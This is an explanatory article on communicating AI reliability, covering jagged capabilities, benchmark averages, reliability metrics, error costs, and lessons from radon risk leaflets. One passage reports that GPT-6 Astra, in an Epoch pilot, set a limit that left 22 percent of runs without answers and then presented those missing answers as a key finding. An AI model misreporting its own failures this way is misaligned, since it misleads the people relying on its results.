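# Communicating how reliable AI is at particular tasks to policymakers and the public

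## How an AI system's reliability depends on the task, the conditions and the cost of error

The reliability of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is how often and how consistently it does one kind of task acceptably under stated conditions. Reliability depends on both the system and the task, so the same system can be dependable at one task and poor at another that looks similar. Communicating reliability means giving people who neither built nor tested a system an accurate idea of where and how far they can depend on it. This work draws on computer science for its measurements and on risk communication, the study of how to tell people about hazards so that they can make good decisions.

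Most of the AI systems discussed here run on large language models, which are programs trained on enormous amounts of text to produce text or computer code in reply to instructions. A chatbot is a language model that users converse with. An agent is a language model with tools that let it browse the web, run programs or change records in a database, sometimes for hours without human intervention. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by the AI company Anthropic of more than 80,000 people around the world, in which unreliability, including the work of checking the output, was the most common concern about AI.

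Most people who have to judge an AI system's reliability are not specialists, and they judge it to make a particular decision. A patient with a rash wants to know whether to act on a chatbot's answer or ring the doctor. An office manager has to decide which of the department's jobs to give to an agent and how much of the output staff should check. A legislator may have to vote on whether a public agency can use AI to process benefit claims, very likely without ever having watched a system process one. They each need to know how reliable a system is at one kind of task and what happens when it gets that task wrong, so a general verdict on AI is little use to them. Many documents are meant to help, from the short structured summaries called model cards to long international reports. The mental models approach is an established way to find out whether such documents work. Writers using it compare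 what specialists know with what an audience believes, write to fill the gaps, and test the result on readers.

### Tasks, tests and uneven ability

A task is a piece of work whose result someone can judge acceptable or not. The success rate is the share of attempts with acceptable results, and the error rate is the share without. Interpreting either rate requires knowing what counts as success. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) includes two figures that measure different things. At OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, agents finished without help an estimated 46 percent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October 2026. At Anthropic, the company's model Claude led 26 percent of AI research and development work in August. That figure weights tasks by human working time, and "leading" a task means doing most of it under supervision.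 Because of these differences, the figures do not show that OpenAI's agents were nearly twice as good.

Researchers mostly measure success rates with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks on which they score AI systems. Benchmarks make systems comparable, but most cover narrow tasks such as fixing a bug or solving a mathematics problem, as Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* points out, and jobs are messier. One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work* makes the same distinction with the example of a professor, who teaches, does research, supports students and fills in annual reports. A system that takes over one of these tasks changes the professor's job without replacing it.

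Current AI systems are far more capable than the chatbots of 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for one of its 2026 models, reports scores of 98 percent on the fourth tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, and 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. The model had already helped solve long-open problems in mathematics. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

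Yet on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate an ordinary computer, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6 percent, at roughly 40 minutes a task. Most people would expect using a computer to be easier than research mathematics. This pattern, in which a system does some hard tasks well and fails at others that look easier, is called jagged capabilities. Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI at work, calls Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI", according to Mowshowitz. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across the full range of tasks. Performance is also uneven within mathematics. OpenAI released a batch of machine-produced results on October 6, 2026, and a day later withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to The Rundown AI.

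Some of the best evidence that AI performs unevenly on real work comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch publishes an index that combines many benchmarks into one score per model. It also grades models on tasks from its own office work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, by the standard it expects of employees. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models this way. None met the employee standard, not even the two at the top of the index, so a manager who relied on the index alone would have had no warning of these results.

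*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in an earlier round of testing, the two leading models of the time, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent. This means that their output satisfied 65 percent of the items on the grading sheet, but every one of the tasks would have gone back for revision if a human had handed it in. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit on output so low that 22 percent of runs could not return an answer, then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models under study. Claude Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered graphic when asked for one in Epoch's house style. But it made acceptable basic charts on the first try most of the time, so Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it. Few outsiders would guess that a model could usually make an acceptable basic chart but not a publishable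 graphic.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how coding agents speed up the company's research and where their performance remains uneven. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the agents' success rates without human help on two technical chores handled by the same staff. From August 1 to October 18, 2026, the estimated rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs (watching the long computations in which a model learns, for signs of trouble) and 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models and delivers their answers to users. Agents also succeeded less often on longer tasks, finishing 46 percent of those that would take a person two to four hours and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. The evaluation group METR has plotted this relation between task length and success in a much-reproduced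 chart.

### Why an average misleads

Suppose a system has an error rate of 2 percent on task A and 20 percent on task B. A testing firm builds a benchmark in which 90 percent of the items are task A, so the system's error rate on the benchmark is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.8 percent. An office buys the system based on this figure, but 70 percent of the office's work is task B. Its staff see errors in 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 20 = 14.6 percent of cases, nearly four times what they expected. The error rate on each task is the same as in testing, but the overall rate is higher because the office does more of task B.

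In general, if a share *w*₁ of the work is of type 1, with error rate *e*₁, and so on through *n* types, the overall error rate is

E = *w*₁*e*₁ + *w*₂*e*₂ + … + *wₙeₙ*

where the shares add up to 1. The error rates describe the system. The shares describe whoever is using it, and no developer can know them for every buyer. A published average therefore carries over to a new setting in two circumstances: when the mix of work is the same, or when the system is equally good at everything. (An accidental cancellation could also do it, but no one should plan on that.) The more jagged the system, the more the mix matters.

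Changing the mix can also reverse a ranking. Put a second system beside the first, a little worse at A and much better at B:

| | Errors on task A | Errors on task B | Benchmark (90% A) | Office (70% B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First system | 2% | 20% | 3.8% | 14.6% |
| Second system | 4% | 5% | 4.1% | 4.7% |

The first system wins on the benchmark, but the second makes about a third as many errors in the office. Real rankings also change with the task. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch's overall index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) scored later models on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including law, biology and chip design. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but called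 it bad at software engineering.

Trends over time are open to the same objection. OpenAI's figure for two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent, but the company warned, as EconoTimes reported, that its researchers may have changed what they hand to agents. If a laboratory delegated only the two kinds of work with the success rates above, 79 and 25 percent, raising the share of monitoring from 20 to 40 percent would lift overall success from about 36 to about 47 percent with no change in the agents. The real rise is larger, and better models surely account for some of it, but the published figures do not show how much.

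*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), by the economist Joshua Gans, describes the problem in general terms. It places every possible question along a line, and the right answer changes by random steps from one point to the next. The AI system knows the answer at scattered points and makes the best possible guess in between. Its guesses are good close to a known point and worst in the middle of a wide gap. If the changes in the right answer have variance *s* per unit of distance, the expected squared error, averaged across a gap of length *L*, is *sL*/6.

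A user's question that falls at random on the line is more likely to land in a wide gap than a narrow one, because wide gaps take up more of the line. When the known points are also scattered at random, the gap around the question is on average twice as long as the average gap, so the user's expected error is twice what the average gap would suggest. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. It also explains why a passenger who arrives at a random moment waits longer for an irregular bus than the average interval implies. Adding more known points, which in this model represents training a bigger system, shrinks all the errors but leaves some gaps much wider than others, so performance stays jagged even as average quality improves.

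The useful part of Gans's model is its comparison of two users. One knows only the system's average quality and must accept or reject it wholesale. The other knows roughly where the system's gaps are and uses it only outside them. The second user can benefit even in a field where wholesale adoption would be a mistake, so information about where a system works is valuable even if the system itself does not improve. The model's factor of two is not a forecast, because real tasks do not lie on a line and real systems do not guess optimally.

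### What changes from one run to the next

The error rate for a task, treated as fixed so far, varies with conditions such as the wording of the request or a database timing out, and sometimes for no visible reason. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University drew on aviation, nuclear power and car safety to divide reliability into four dimensions, which they measure with twelve metrics.

Consistency is whether an agent does the same thing when it repeats a task under identical conditions. One metric computes (2*p* − 1)² for each task, where *p* is the agent's success rate over several runs. The result is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Suppose two agents both succeed in 80 percent of attempts on ten tasks. The first always succeeds at the same eight tasks and always fails the other two, so its consistency is 1. The second has an 80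 percent chance of success on every task, so its consistency is 0.36. If its runs are independent, the second agent is almost certain to get a given task right at least once in five tries, but will get it right all five times only about a third of the time. A user can learn which tasks the first agent fails and work around them, but the second agent's failures have no such pattern. Because an agent that always fails also scores 1, the metric makes sense only beside the success rate. Other consistency metrics track whether an agent takes similar steps each time and whether its costs stay steady.

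Robustness is how well an agent maintains its performance when conditions change. The measure is accuracy under the changed conditions divided by ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. The changes include faults in the agent's tools, harmless alterations such as a new date format, and rewordings of the request, such as "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription".

Predictability concerns whether a user can tell from the agent's stated confidence when to expect failure. It has two easily confused parts, calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that the agent succeeds on, for example, 80 percent of the tasks for which it states 80 percent confidence. Discrimination means that it states higher confidence when it succeeds than when it fails. An agent that stated 80 percent confidence in every answer and was right 80 percent of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence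 would not help a user decide which answers to check.

Safety, in the narrow sense used here, is how often an agent breaks a rule during a task and how bad the consequences are. The score is 1 minus the product of the chance of a violation and its average severity. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide rare disasters.

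Researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 assistant tasks that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, including refunds and booking changes. The researchers used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors. Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers also tested the models with five rewordings of each request and with faults injected at a rate of 20 percent.

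Over those two years, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only a little, moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed on repeat attempts. They coped well with technical faults but much less evenly with reworded instructions, the reverse of what one would expect from ordinary software. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, while discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. Larger models were often no more consistent than small ones, and sometimes less so. Agents broke rules less often over time, and their most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds. Princeton University adds on its key findings page that reliability profiles depend heavily on the type of task, so an agent that is reliable at open-ended reasoning may struggle with structured customer service, and vice versa.

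The results come from only two benchmarks, and the agents ran in only one software setup on each. The newest models in the set, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are also older than the ones Epoch tested in November. Measuring consistency separately is still useful when agents succeed 25 or even 79 percent of the time. It would become redundant if an agent always succeeded, since that agent would be consistent by definition.

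### What an error costs

"Ace" is a generous verb in the title *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). Whether it fits depends on what happens after the agents get the other 21 percent wrong. An error does little harm if an engineer notices the trouble an hour later, but if a faulty run uses a week of computing first, 79 percent may be a poor score. The stakes of a use are how much harm an error would do there and who would bear it.

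Suppose that both kinds of work in the office example are forms, that the system saves $5 of staff time on each form, and that each error costs $50 to correct. Using the system saves money as long as the error rate is below 5/50, or 10 percent. Based on the benchmark's error rate of 3.8 percent, the manager expects to gain $310 on every hundred forms. At the true rate of 14.6 percent, the office loses $230. If the manager knows the error rate for each type of form, the office can use the system for only the 30 type A forms and gain $120. This manager corresponds to the better-informed user in Gans's model, and the extra information accounts for the whole difference between losing $230 and gaining $120.

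If the error rate stays at 2 percent, the expected loss depends on the cost of each error. At $50 an error, the expected loss is $1 a form, compared with $5 saved. At $250, the loss equals the saving. If the form is a benefit claim and a wrong refusal costs the claimant $2,000 in missed rent and penalties, the expected loss is $40 a form, eight times the saving, even though the system does the same task equally well. The claimant bears this loss while the agency still saves $5, so an official who looked only at the agency's accounts would see a success.

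Some costs cannot be meaningfully averaged. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that behaves safely 99 percent of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1 percent. They contrast AI testing practices with those of American aviation regulators, who aim for no more than one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours. They also point to a New York City government chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice. A shopkeeper who followed that advice would have broken the law, rather than the city that ran the chatbot.

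Human review changes this calculation, because catching an error before it takes effect greatly reduces its cost. An agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be useful as an assistant but, Rabanser and colleagues argue, unacceptable working alone. If checking a form takes as long as filling it in, however, the $5 saving is gone, and a reviewer who can check only some of the forms needs to know which ones. The agent's stated confidence would be the natural guide, but on GAIA's open-ended tasks it had not become noticeably better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. A legislator who writes "a human must review each decision" into a bill is therefore also relying on the reviewer's success rate, which the bill's sponsors ought to be able to state.

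## The radon leaflets and the method they were tested with

The best-known application of the mental models approach concerns radon, a colorless, odorless gas that seeps out of the ground and collects in houses. Breathing it for years can cause lung cancer, especially in smokers. Homeowners can measure it with an inexpensive test kit, and if the level is high, a contractor can usually lower it. *Conventional Wisdom on Risk Communication and Evidence from a Field Experiment* (Johnson and Fisher, 1989) explains that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had no good way to regulate a natural gas in people's homes in the 1980s, so it tried to persuade homeowners to act voluntarily. Few of them were worried. *Risk Perception, Communication, and Management* (Bostrom, 1994) notes that experts in a 1987 EPA study ranked indoor radon at the top of 31 environmental problems, alongside workers'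 exposure to chemicals. Respondents to opinion polls placed it at or near the bottom of 25.

In 1986 the agency published *A Citizen's Guide to Radon*, a pamphlet meant to help readers understand the problem and decide whether to do anything about it. Morgan (1997), in *Public Perception, Understanding, and Values*, describes the usual way of producing such a pamphlet. Someone asks a radiation specialist what the public should know, and a public relations firm packages the answer. Nobody finds out what readers already believe or works out the minimum they need to know to decide.

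A team at Carnegie Mellon University, including Granger Morgan, Baruch Fischhoff, Ann Bostrom and Cynthia Atman, started by interviewing potential readers. In the interviews, published in 1992, 63 percent of people mentioned that radon causes cancer, but only 21 percent named lung cancer, and 29 percent named breast cancer. More than half thought radon affects plants, and 21 percent thought it comes from garbage. (These percentages would fit a group of 24 people, where 21 percent would be five people.) Bostrom reports that half of the people interviewed did not mention techniques for reducing radon even when the interviewer prompted them directly.

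The most damaging belief was that radon contaminates a house permanently. According to Morgan, about a third of Americans believed this. It was a sensible inference, because they had heard of long-lived nuclear waste and lingering pesticides. Nobody had told them that radon breaks down within days and its decay products are very short-lived, so the contamination goes away once the gas stops coming in.

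This belief undermined the EPA's main advice, which was to measure. Householders who thought nothing could be done about radon had little to gain from a test, and a bad result would bring worry and a moral dilemma when they sold the house. Morgan writes that they "may have quite rationally concluded that they would be better off not measuring". Even an accurate pamphlet could leave these readers with a good reason to ignore it.

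The team then wrote two leaflets of its own. In *Designing Risk Communications*, Atman, Bostrom and colleagues (1994) compared them with the EPA's widely distributed brochure. They found roughly the same expert facts in all three, but the new leaflets met higher standards on other criteria of content, structure and organization. The researchers compared only the texts, two of which they had written, and took the criteria from their own method, so the comparison cannot show that readers understood more. It does show that the leaflets differed mainly in which gaps they addressed and how they arranged the material.

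### From a decision to a draft

In *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2023), Kara Morgan and Baruch Fischhoff divide the approach into five steps. Accounts from the 1990s divide much the same work into four.

The first step is to identify the decision the audience faces and the science relevant to it. Researchers ask the audience what they want and what they can do, ask scientists what they know that is relevant, and go back and forth until the two match. This excludes a lot of true information. For example, Bostrom notes that lead is one of radon's decay products, which doesn't help a homeowner who wants less radon.

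Next, researchers draw the expert model, usually as an influence diagram. Each factor that affects the outcome is a node, and an arrow joins two nodes if knowing one should change a prediction about the other. For example, an arrow runs from age to severe COVID-19 because a patient's age helps predict how ill they will get. The diagram pools several specialists' knowledge because one specialist rarely knows everything the decision depends on.

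The third step is to interview the audience. The radon interviews opened with "Tell me what you know about radon and any risks it poses", and the interviewer then repeated the person's own statements and asked for more. Specific questions came only at the end, because people can learn the answer from the question. The team first sent out engineering graduate students with tape recorders, but within minutes most of the people they interviewed realized that the students knew about radon and began questioning them. The team then hired a public health nurse and trained her to add no information of her own.

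A small number of interviews is enough to collect the common beliefs. Morgan found that new ideas almost stopped appearing after about 20, and Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom (2013), in *Assessing what to address in science communication*, put the usual number at 10 to 15. They also prefer individual interviews to focus groups for this purpose, because people in a group tend to keep quiet about beliefs that the others do not share. So few interviews cannot show how widespread a belief is, so researchers follow them with a survey of a larger sample. In a study of power lines, one person explained that radiation leaks out of nuclear plants, travels along the wires and drips off onto people. The researchers thought they had a serious problem until later studies showed that hardly anyone else believed this.

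In the fourth step, researchers compare the two models and correct both. The writers plan to supply what the audience is missing, and the researchers add what the experts are missing to the diagram, bringing in another specialist if necessary. Kara Morgan and Fischhoff cite a study in Kenya of why farmers rejected a chemical dip for disinfecting poultry carcasses. The food safety experts had not known that consumers were afraid of the chemical and did not want to buy the treated birds.

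The last step is to write and test the leaflet. Interviews usually reveal more gaps in people's knowledge than a leaflet can fill. In *Development and Evaluation of Communications*, a chapter of the team's book on the approach, Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues recommend choosing the facts that would make the greatest difference to the greatest share of the audience. With a complete numerical model, writers could calculate the percentage of people who would decide differently after learning each fact. They can usually leave out a central scientific fact if everyone already knows it, or a little-known fact if learning it wouldn't change what anyone does.

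### Finding out whether readers understood

Testing matters because experts are poor judges of what will work. The Chemical Manufacturers Association commissioned three leading specialists in risk communication to write a manual for plant managers, with 14 sample passages ranked from very acceptable to very unacceptable. Bostrom and Morgan both recount that when researchers showed the passages to four groups of people, the groups' ratings did not correlate with the specialists'. Similarly, colleagues and many outside experts had already corrected the Carnegie Mellon team's brochure on climate change when a group of blue-collar readers said they got lost in it, so the team added a two-page overview. Morgan writes that the team found important problems in every evaluation it ran.

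*Evaluating Risk Communications* (Bostrom, Atman and colleagues, 1994) compared the three radon brochures using several methods, each of which detects a different kind of failure.

In think-aloud reading, people from the intended audience read a draft and say what they are thinking as they go. The researcher learns where they stumble, which sentences they misunderstand, and what information they look for but cannot find. The method needs few people and works on a rough draft, but it does not measure how much readers will remember or use.

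To test problem solving, researchers describe a situation and ask the reader what to do. They might describe a neighbor who has had a high radon reading and is about to sell the house. A reader who has memorized "radon can be reduced" but still thinks the contamination is permanent may give the neighbor bad advice, and a simple recall question would not reveal that misunderstanding.

The third method is a true-false test that lets people express uncertainty. The radon version offered five answers: true, maybe true, don't know, maybe false and false. One item was "Radon contaminated surfaces stay contaminated unless they are cleaned or renovated", and another attributed some radon to rotting garbage. Someone who is sure of a false statement needs a correction, while someone who is unsure may need only the fact. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom later advised against offering "don't know", because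 people choose it instead of revealing a belief they hold weakly. They suggest asking people to answer true or false and then to say how sure they are, from 50 percent (a guess) to 100 percent. Wrong answers given with confidence need attention, and so do right answers given with little confidence, because people may not act on something they half believe.

### The New York study

A much larger experiment in New York State showed that the result of a test depends on what it measures. The state's energy research authority had placed radon monitors in about 2,300 single-family homes, and the EPA paid for materials to explain the readings. Researchers wrote four booklets. Two expressed the risk in numbers, such as the likely range of lung cancers per 1,000 people exposed at a given level, and two used only words. One booklet in each pair gave instructions, and the other encouraged readers to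 make their own judgments. Other homeowners received the EPA's *Citizen's Guide* or a one-page fact sheet. Interviewers surveyed the homeowners by telephone in the summer of 1986 and again shortly after the readings and booklets went out in December.

The booklet that used words and left the judgment to readers improved scores on a radon quiz the most. The two booklets with numbers did best at bringing people's sense of their own risk closer to the measured risk. The booklets that gave instructions and the EPA's guide did most to reduce homeowners' demand for further information. None of the five was best on all three measures, and the fact sheet did poorly on all of them, as EPA's *Communicating radon risk effectively* also records. Johnson and Fisher conclude that communicators must decide which task they want people to be able to do.

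The third measure, whether readers wanted more information, is questionable. Readers may want no more because the booklet was sufficient, or because firm instructions made it feel sufficient. If the researchers had used only this measure, they would have favored the booklets with instructions and missed that another booklet taught people more. Numbers clearly helped people judge how serious their own exposure was, despite the conventional wisdom that the public cannot handle probabilities. However, numbers did not make people better at finding their place on a colored risk chart.

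The experiment also could not show who went on to fix their house, because researchers had asked homeowners to wait for the full year's readings before acting. Most readings were low, and average concern about radon fell appropriately, from 4.2 to 3.4 on a ten-point scale. The information also reduced concern about hazardous waste, from 4.3 to 3.6, although nobody had told the homeowners anything about that risk.

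### An expert model for relying on an AI answer

The first two steps carry over to AI fairly directly. Take the decision whether to rely on an AI system's answer without checking it. The outcome is what the user, or someone else, gains or loses. Four factors have arrows leading straight to it: the chance that the answer is wrong (*p*), the cost of an error (*C*), the share of errors that a check would catch (*d*), and the cost of the check itself (*k*). On average, relying on the answer costs *pC*. Checking costs *k*, plus whatever errors slip through, *p*(1 − *d*)*C*. Checking is therefore worthwhile when

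*pdC* > *k*

Suppose a self-employed plumber asks a chatbot whether a van repair is tax-deductible, and a wrong answer would cost $300. Checking the tax agency's website would take ten minutes, worth $5 of the plumber's time, and would catch 80 percent of errors. If the chatbot is wrong about such questions 5 percent of the time, the check prevents an average loss of 0.05 × 0.8 × $300 = $12, so it is worth doing. The break-even error rate is 5 ÷ (0.8 × 300), or about 2 percent. Learning that the true rate is 10 percent instead of 5 would not change the plumber's decision, but learning that it is 1 percent would. If the question is how to convert a recipe and the worst outcome is a ruined $10 dinner, an equally long and effective check would be worthwhile only if the chatbot were wrong more than 60 percent of the time.

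More arrows lead into the first four factors. The chance of error depends on the kind of task, the system and its tools, and conditions such as how the user words the request and what they leave out. The arrow from the kind of task is thick because AI capabilities are uneven across tasks. The system's stated confidence has an arrow to the chance of error only for tasks where it helps tell right answers from wrong ones. The share of errors caught depends on the kind of check. Asking the same system again will expose errors that come and go between runs, but errors it makes every time show up only when the answer is checked against an independent source. How much harm an error does depends on whether anyone can undo it and, as with the benefit claims, on who bears the harm.

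This is a specialist's first draft, and interviews would change it. A clerk with a quota may have no time to check anything, in which case the decision is whether to use the system at all. People may also draw arrows that no specialist would, such as one from how well an answer is written to whether it is correct.

### The communication standard

The radon work and this model together yield five questions to ask of any document about AI reliability.

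1. Does the document serve a named decision by a named audience? The New York booklets had no overall winner because each suited a different task. "The public" is rarely a sufficient answer.

2. Does it give the facts that the decision turns on? For AI these are the task, the success rate, the conditions under which someone measured it, and the cost of an error. If one is missing, readers have to guess it, as the plumber would have to guess *p* from a general score.

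3. Does it rest on research into what the audience believes? The EPA's first guide shows what can happen otherwise.

4. Does it use the audience's words? Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom describe teenage girls who had heard the advice to practice abstinence and thought that it permitted anal sex, which carries a higher risk of infection. Engineers speak of a "100-year flood", meaning one with a 1 percent chance of happening each year, and other people understand it as something more likely and more predictable. Plain words can mislead too. When surveys asked about "prices in general" to avoid the word "inflation", some people answered about the price of gas.

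5. Did anyone test comprehension? A comprehension test checks whether readers can recall, interpret and apply a message. Whether they like it or trust it is a separate matter, and so is whether other experts approve of it.

The EPA's 1986 guide does reasonably well on the first question because its stated purpose was to help readers decide whether to reduce their radon levels. It fails the third because the agency did not know about the belief that radon contamination is permanent. It gets some credit on the fifth for the New York study, though the guide was already in circulation by then. The Carnegie Mellon team briefed the agency before the second edition came out in 1992, and Morgan calls that edition much improved. Its stated aim had also changed and was now to encourage people to reduce their risk. Bostrom classes this as advocacy, which needs to be tested differently, by whether people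 did what the agency wanted.

A document can satisfy all five questions and still be wrong, so technical review remains necessary. A report written for engineers does not have to be usable by patients, but it is a mistake to offer it to a patient as though it would help.

### Objections to the method

Critics use the term "deficit model" for the idea that the public disagrees with scientists because it lacks knowledge, and that the remedy is to supply more. A method that looks for gaps between lay beliefs and an expert model seems open to the same criticism. Branden Johnson (1993), in a critical review of research on lay perceptions of risk, objects to treating knowledge and ignorance as two ends of a single scale. For example, a homeowner who knows nothing about radioactive decay may still know a great deal about what it would take to sell the house.

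Proponents reply that the approach grew out of dissatisfaction with blaming the audience. Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues (2001), in *Our Mental Models Approach*, argue that communicators who dismiss the public as stupid or hysterical deprive it of information and respect. In *Issues in Science and Technology*, Kara Morgan and Fischhoff add that scientists have often failed to understand the public. In the Kenyan study, it was the experts' model that needed correcting.

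This answers part of the charge. The method still treats beliefs as mistakes when they conflict with the expert model, which is harmless only where the experts' judgments are purely factual. Bostrom, in *Risk Perceptions* (1997), concedes that experts' risk assessments also contain value judgments, such as whether to count illnesses as well as deaths. Experts disagree with each other too. University scientists, for example, see greater risks in nuclear power and radioactive waste than scientists who work as business consultants. Bostrom also warns that a misconception and a disagreement can be hard to tell apart. It is a misconception that radon permanently contaminates a house, but someone who opposes letting AI decide benefit claims even at an error rate of 1 percent may have every fact right and want a person to be accountable. A leaflet writer would be wrong to list that objection as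 a gap in knowledge.

Another objection is that trust and values matter more than facts. People do consider more than the probability and size of a harm. They care whether a risk is voluntary, controllable or potentially catastrophic, and their view of the source affects how they read the message. The record on radon supports this objection, because campaigns in many countries have raised awareness but few people test their homes or fix them. Proponents answer that they aim to help people decide by their own values, so they don't consider it a failure when someone understands the risk and accepts it. They also expect honest, tested information to earn trust over time. This is plausible, but Kara Morgan and Fischhoff give no measurements of trust before and after.

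The interviews can also reveal when something other than a lack of facts is the obstacle. In the work with teenage girls, many felt that they had little control over sexual decisions and found it hard to discuss safe sex with a partner. The researchers therefore made a DVD that taught negotiation as well as the risks, which probably did more than a leaflet of facts would have. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom report that the DVD increased abstinence, increased condom use among those who did have sex, and made infection less likely six months later.

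The last objection is that the method is slow and expensive. In *The Limits of Science Communication?*, a reply to Kara Morgan and Fischhoff in Issues in Science and Technology, a contributor from Harvard's school of public health argues that such close engagement with an audience is unusual and cannot scale to the general public or to global risks. This is partly a misunderstanding, because researchers only have to interview a sample of the audience. After 20 interviews, a survey and some rounds of testing, they can send the same leaflet to millions. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom point out that on many topics other researchers have already done much of the work. Skipping the research can also be expensive, as it was for the EPA, which mailed out hundreds of thousands of copies of its first guide.

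With AI, speed is a bigger difficulty than scale. OpenAI's estimate of how often its agents finished two-to-four-hour research tasks doubled between March and October 2026, so a leaflet that took a year to develop would contain old numbers when it appeared. But only the success rates need replacing with every major release. The factors in the expert model will probably outlast several generations of systems, and researchers would need to repeat the survey from time to time because people's beliefs may shift as they use AI more. A writer who keeps the success rates in a separate panel can update them without starting again, as long as someone checks that readers understand the new figures.

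## What people conclude about an AI system from a few of its answers

Many homeowners in the radon interviews had drawn a sensible but false conclusion from what they had heard about nuclear waste. People draw conclusions about AI systems in a similar way, mostly from the few answers they have seen. A business owner who likes a chatbot's meeting summaries may then have it handle customers' emails without first testing it on any.

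In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) use the term "human generalization function" for how people judge, from a model's answer to one question, whether it will answer another correctly. The function, written *b*(*x* | *x*′, *f*), is the probability a person assigns to model *f* answering question *x* correctly after seeing its answer to a different question, *x*′. Comparing this probability with the person's earlier estimate shows how much the answer changed their mind.

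Two imaginary models illustrate the danger of judging an AI system from a few of its answers. The first can only do arithmetic. The second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. Suppose a student has 60 arithmetic questions and 20 on each kind of calculus. After trying the first model, the student correctly recognizes its limits, gives it only the arithmetic questions and gets 60 right answers. The second model handles some multivariable calculus, so the student assumes it can do all mathematics, gives it all 100 questions and gets 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones.

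The second model can do everything the first can and more, yet the student's error rate has gone from zero to 20 percent. Whether the student is worse off depends on the stakes. If a right answer is worth $1 and a wrong one costs $*c*, the second model yields 80 − 20*c* dollars and the first yields 60, so the first is the better choice if an error costs more than $1. Vafa and colleagues also prove that a reversal like this is possible for almost any pair of models in which one is better across the board. The proof uses hypothetical people who give the better model only a question it gets wrong, so it doesn't show how often reversals happen.

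### The survey

To find out how people generalize, the researchers recruited respondents online. Each one estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had done on another question, and then estimated again. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments, using questions from 79 tasks in two benchmarks, on subjects ranging from law and chemistry to logic puzzles.

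In a pilot with randomly chosen pairs of questions, most people did not change their estimate, a pattern the researchers call sparseness. The researchers then trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to find pairs that would change people's estimates, and concentrated on those over seven rounds. The full collection therefore contains far more changed estimates than random pairs would produce.

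BERT could learn to predict these changes. It predicted a 46 percent chance that people would revise their estimate after a wrong answer and a 32 percent chance after a right one. For example, people may well think worse of a model's chemistry if it gets a basic question about color wrong, but they are unlikely to think better of its chemistry if it answers correctly. One respondent explained a revised estimate with "This question is just math, it should know".

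Most people will not conclude from a model's good answer about a sitcom that it can do arithmetic, which spares them some mistakes. They are misled when two tasks look related but the model's ability at one is a poor guide to its ability at the other. Llama-2, a model from Meta, correctly tracked soccer players as they swapped positions and then failed a nearly identical problem. It also worked out an economic quantity correctly but got a basic arithmetic question wrong. In both cases, people who had seen the right answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

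### Whether better models mislead people more

Vafa and colleagues then scored eight models on how well people's expectations matched the models' performance. A model earns credit when people expect it to succeed and it does, and when they doubt it and it fails. The researchers varied how heavily failures counted to represent different users. Someone who uses a model only when at least 99 percent sure of its answer treats an error as 99 times as important as a right answer. The table compares GPT-4, the most capable model in the set, with Alpaca, a small model built at Stanford.

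| Confidence the user requires | GPT-4 | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.569 | 0.466 |
| 90% | 0.408 | 0.397 |
| 95% | 0.386 | 0.393 |
| 99% | 0.379 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models at the lowest threshold and worst at the highest. The researchers conclude that where mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models can do worse on the questions people choose to give them, because people become overconfident in those models.

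This conclusion is somewhat too strong. The difference in the bottom row is only 0.013, and the researchers inferred which questions people would give a model from beliefs generated with BERT; nobody in the study made those choices. With a second scoring method, GPT-4 was still the best of the eight models at the 95 percent threshold.

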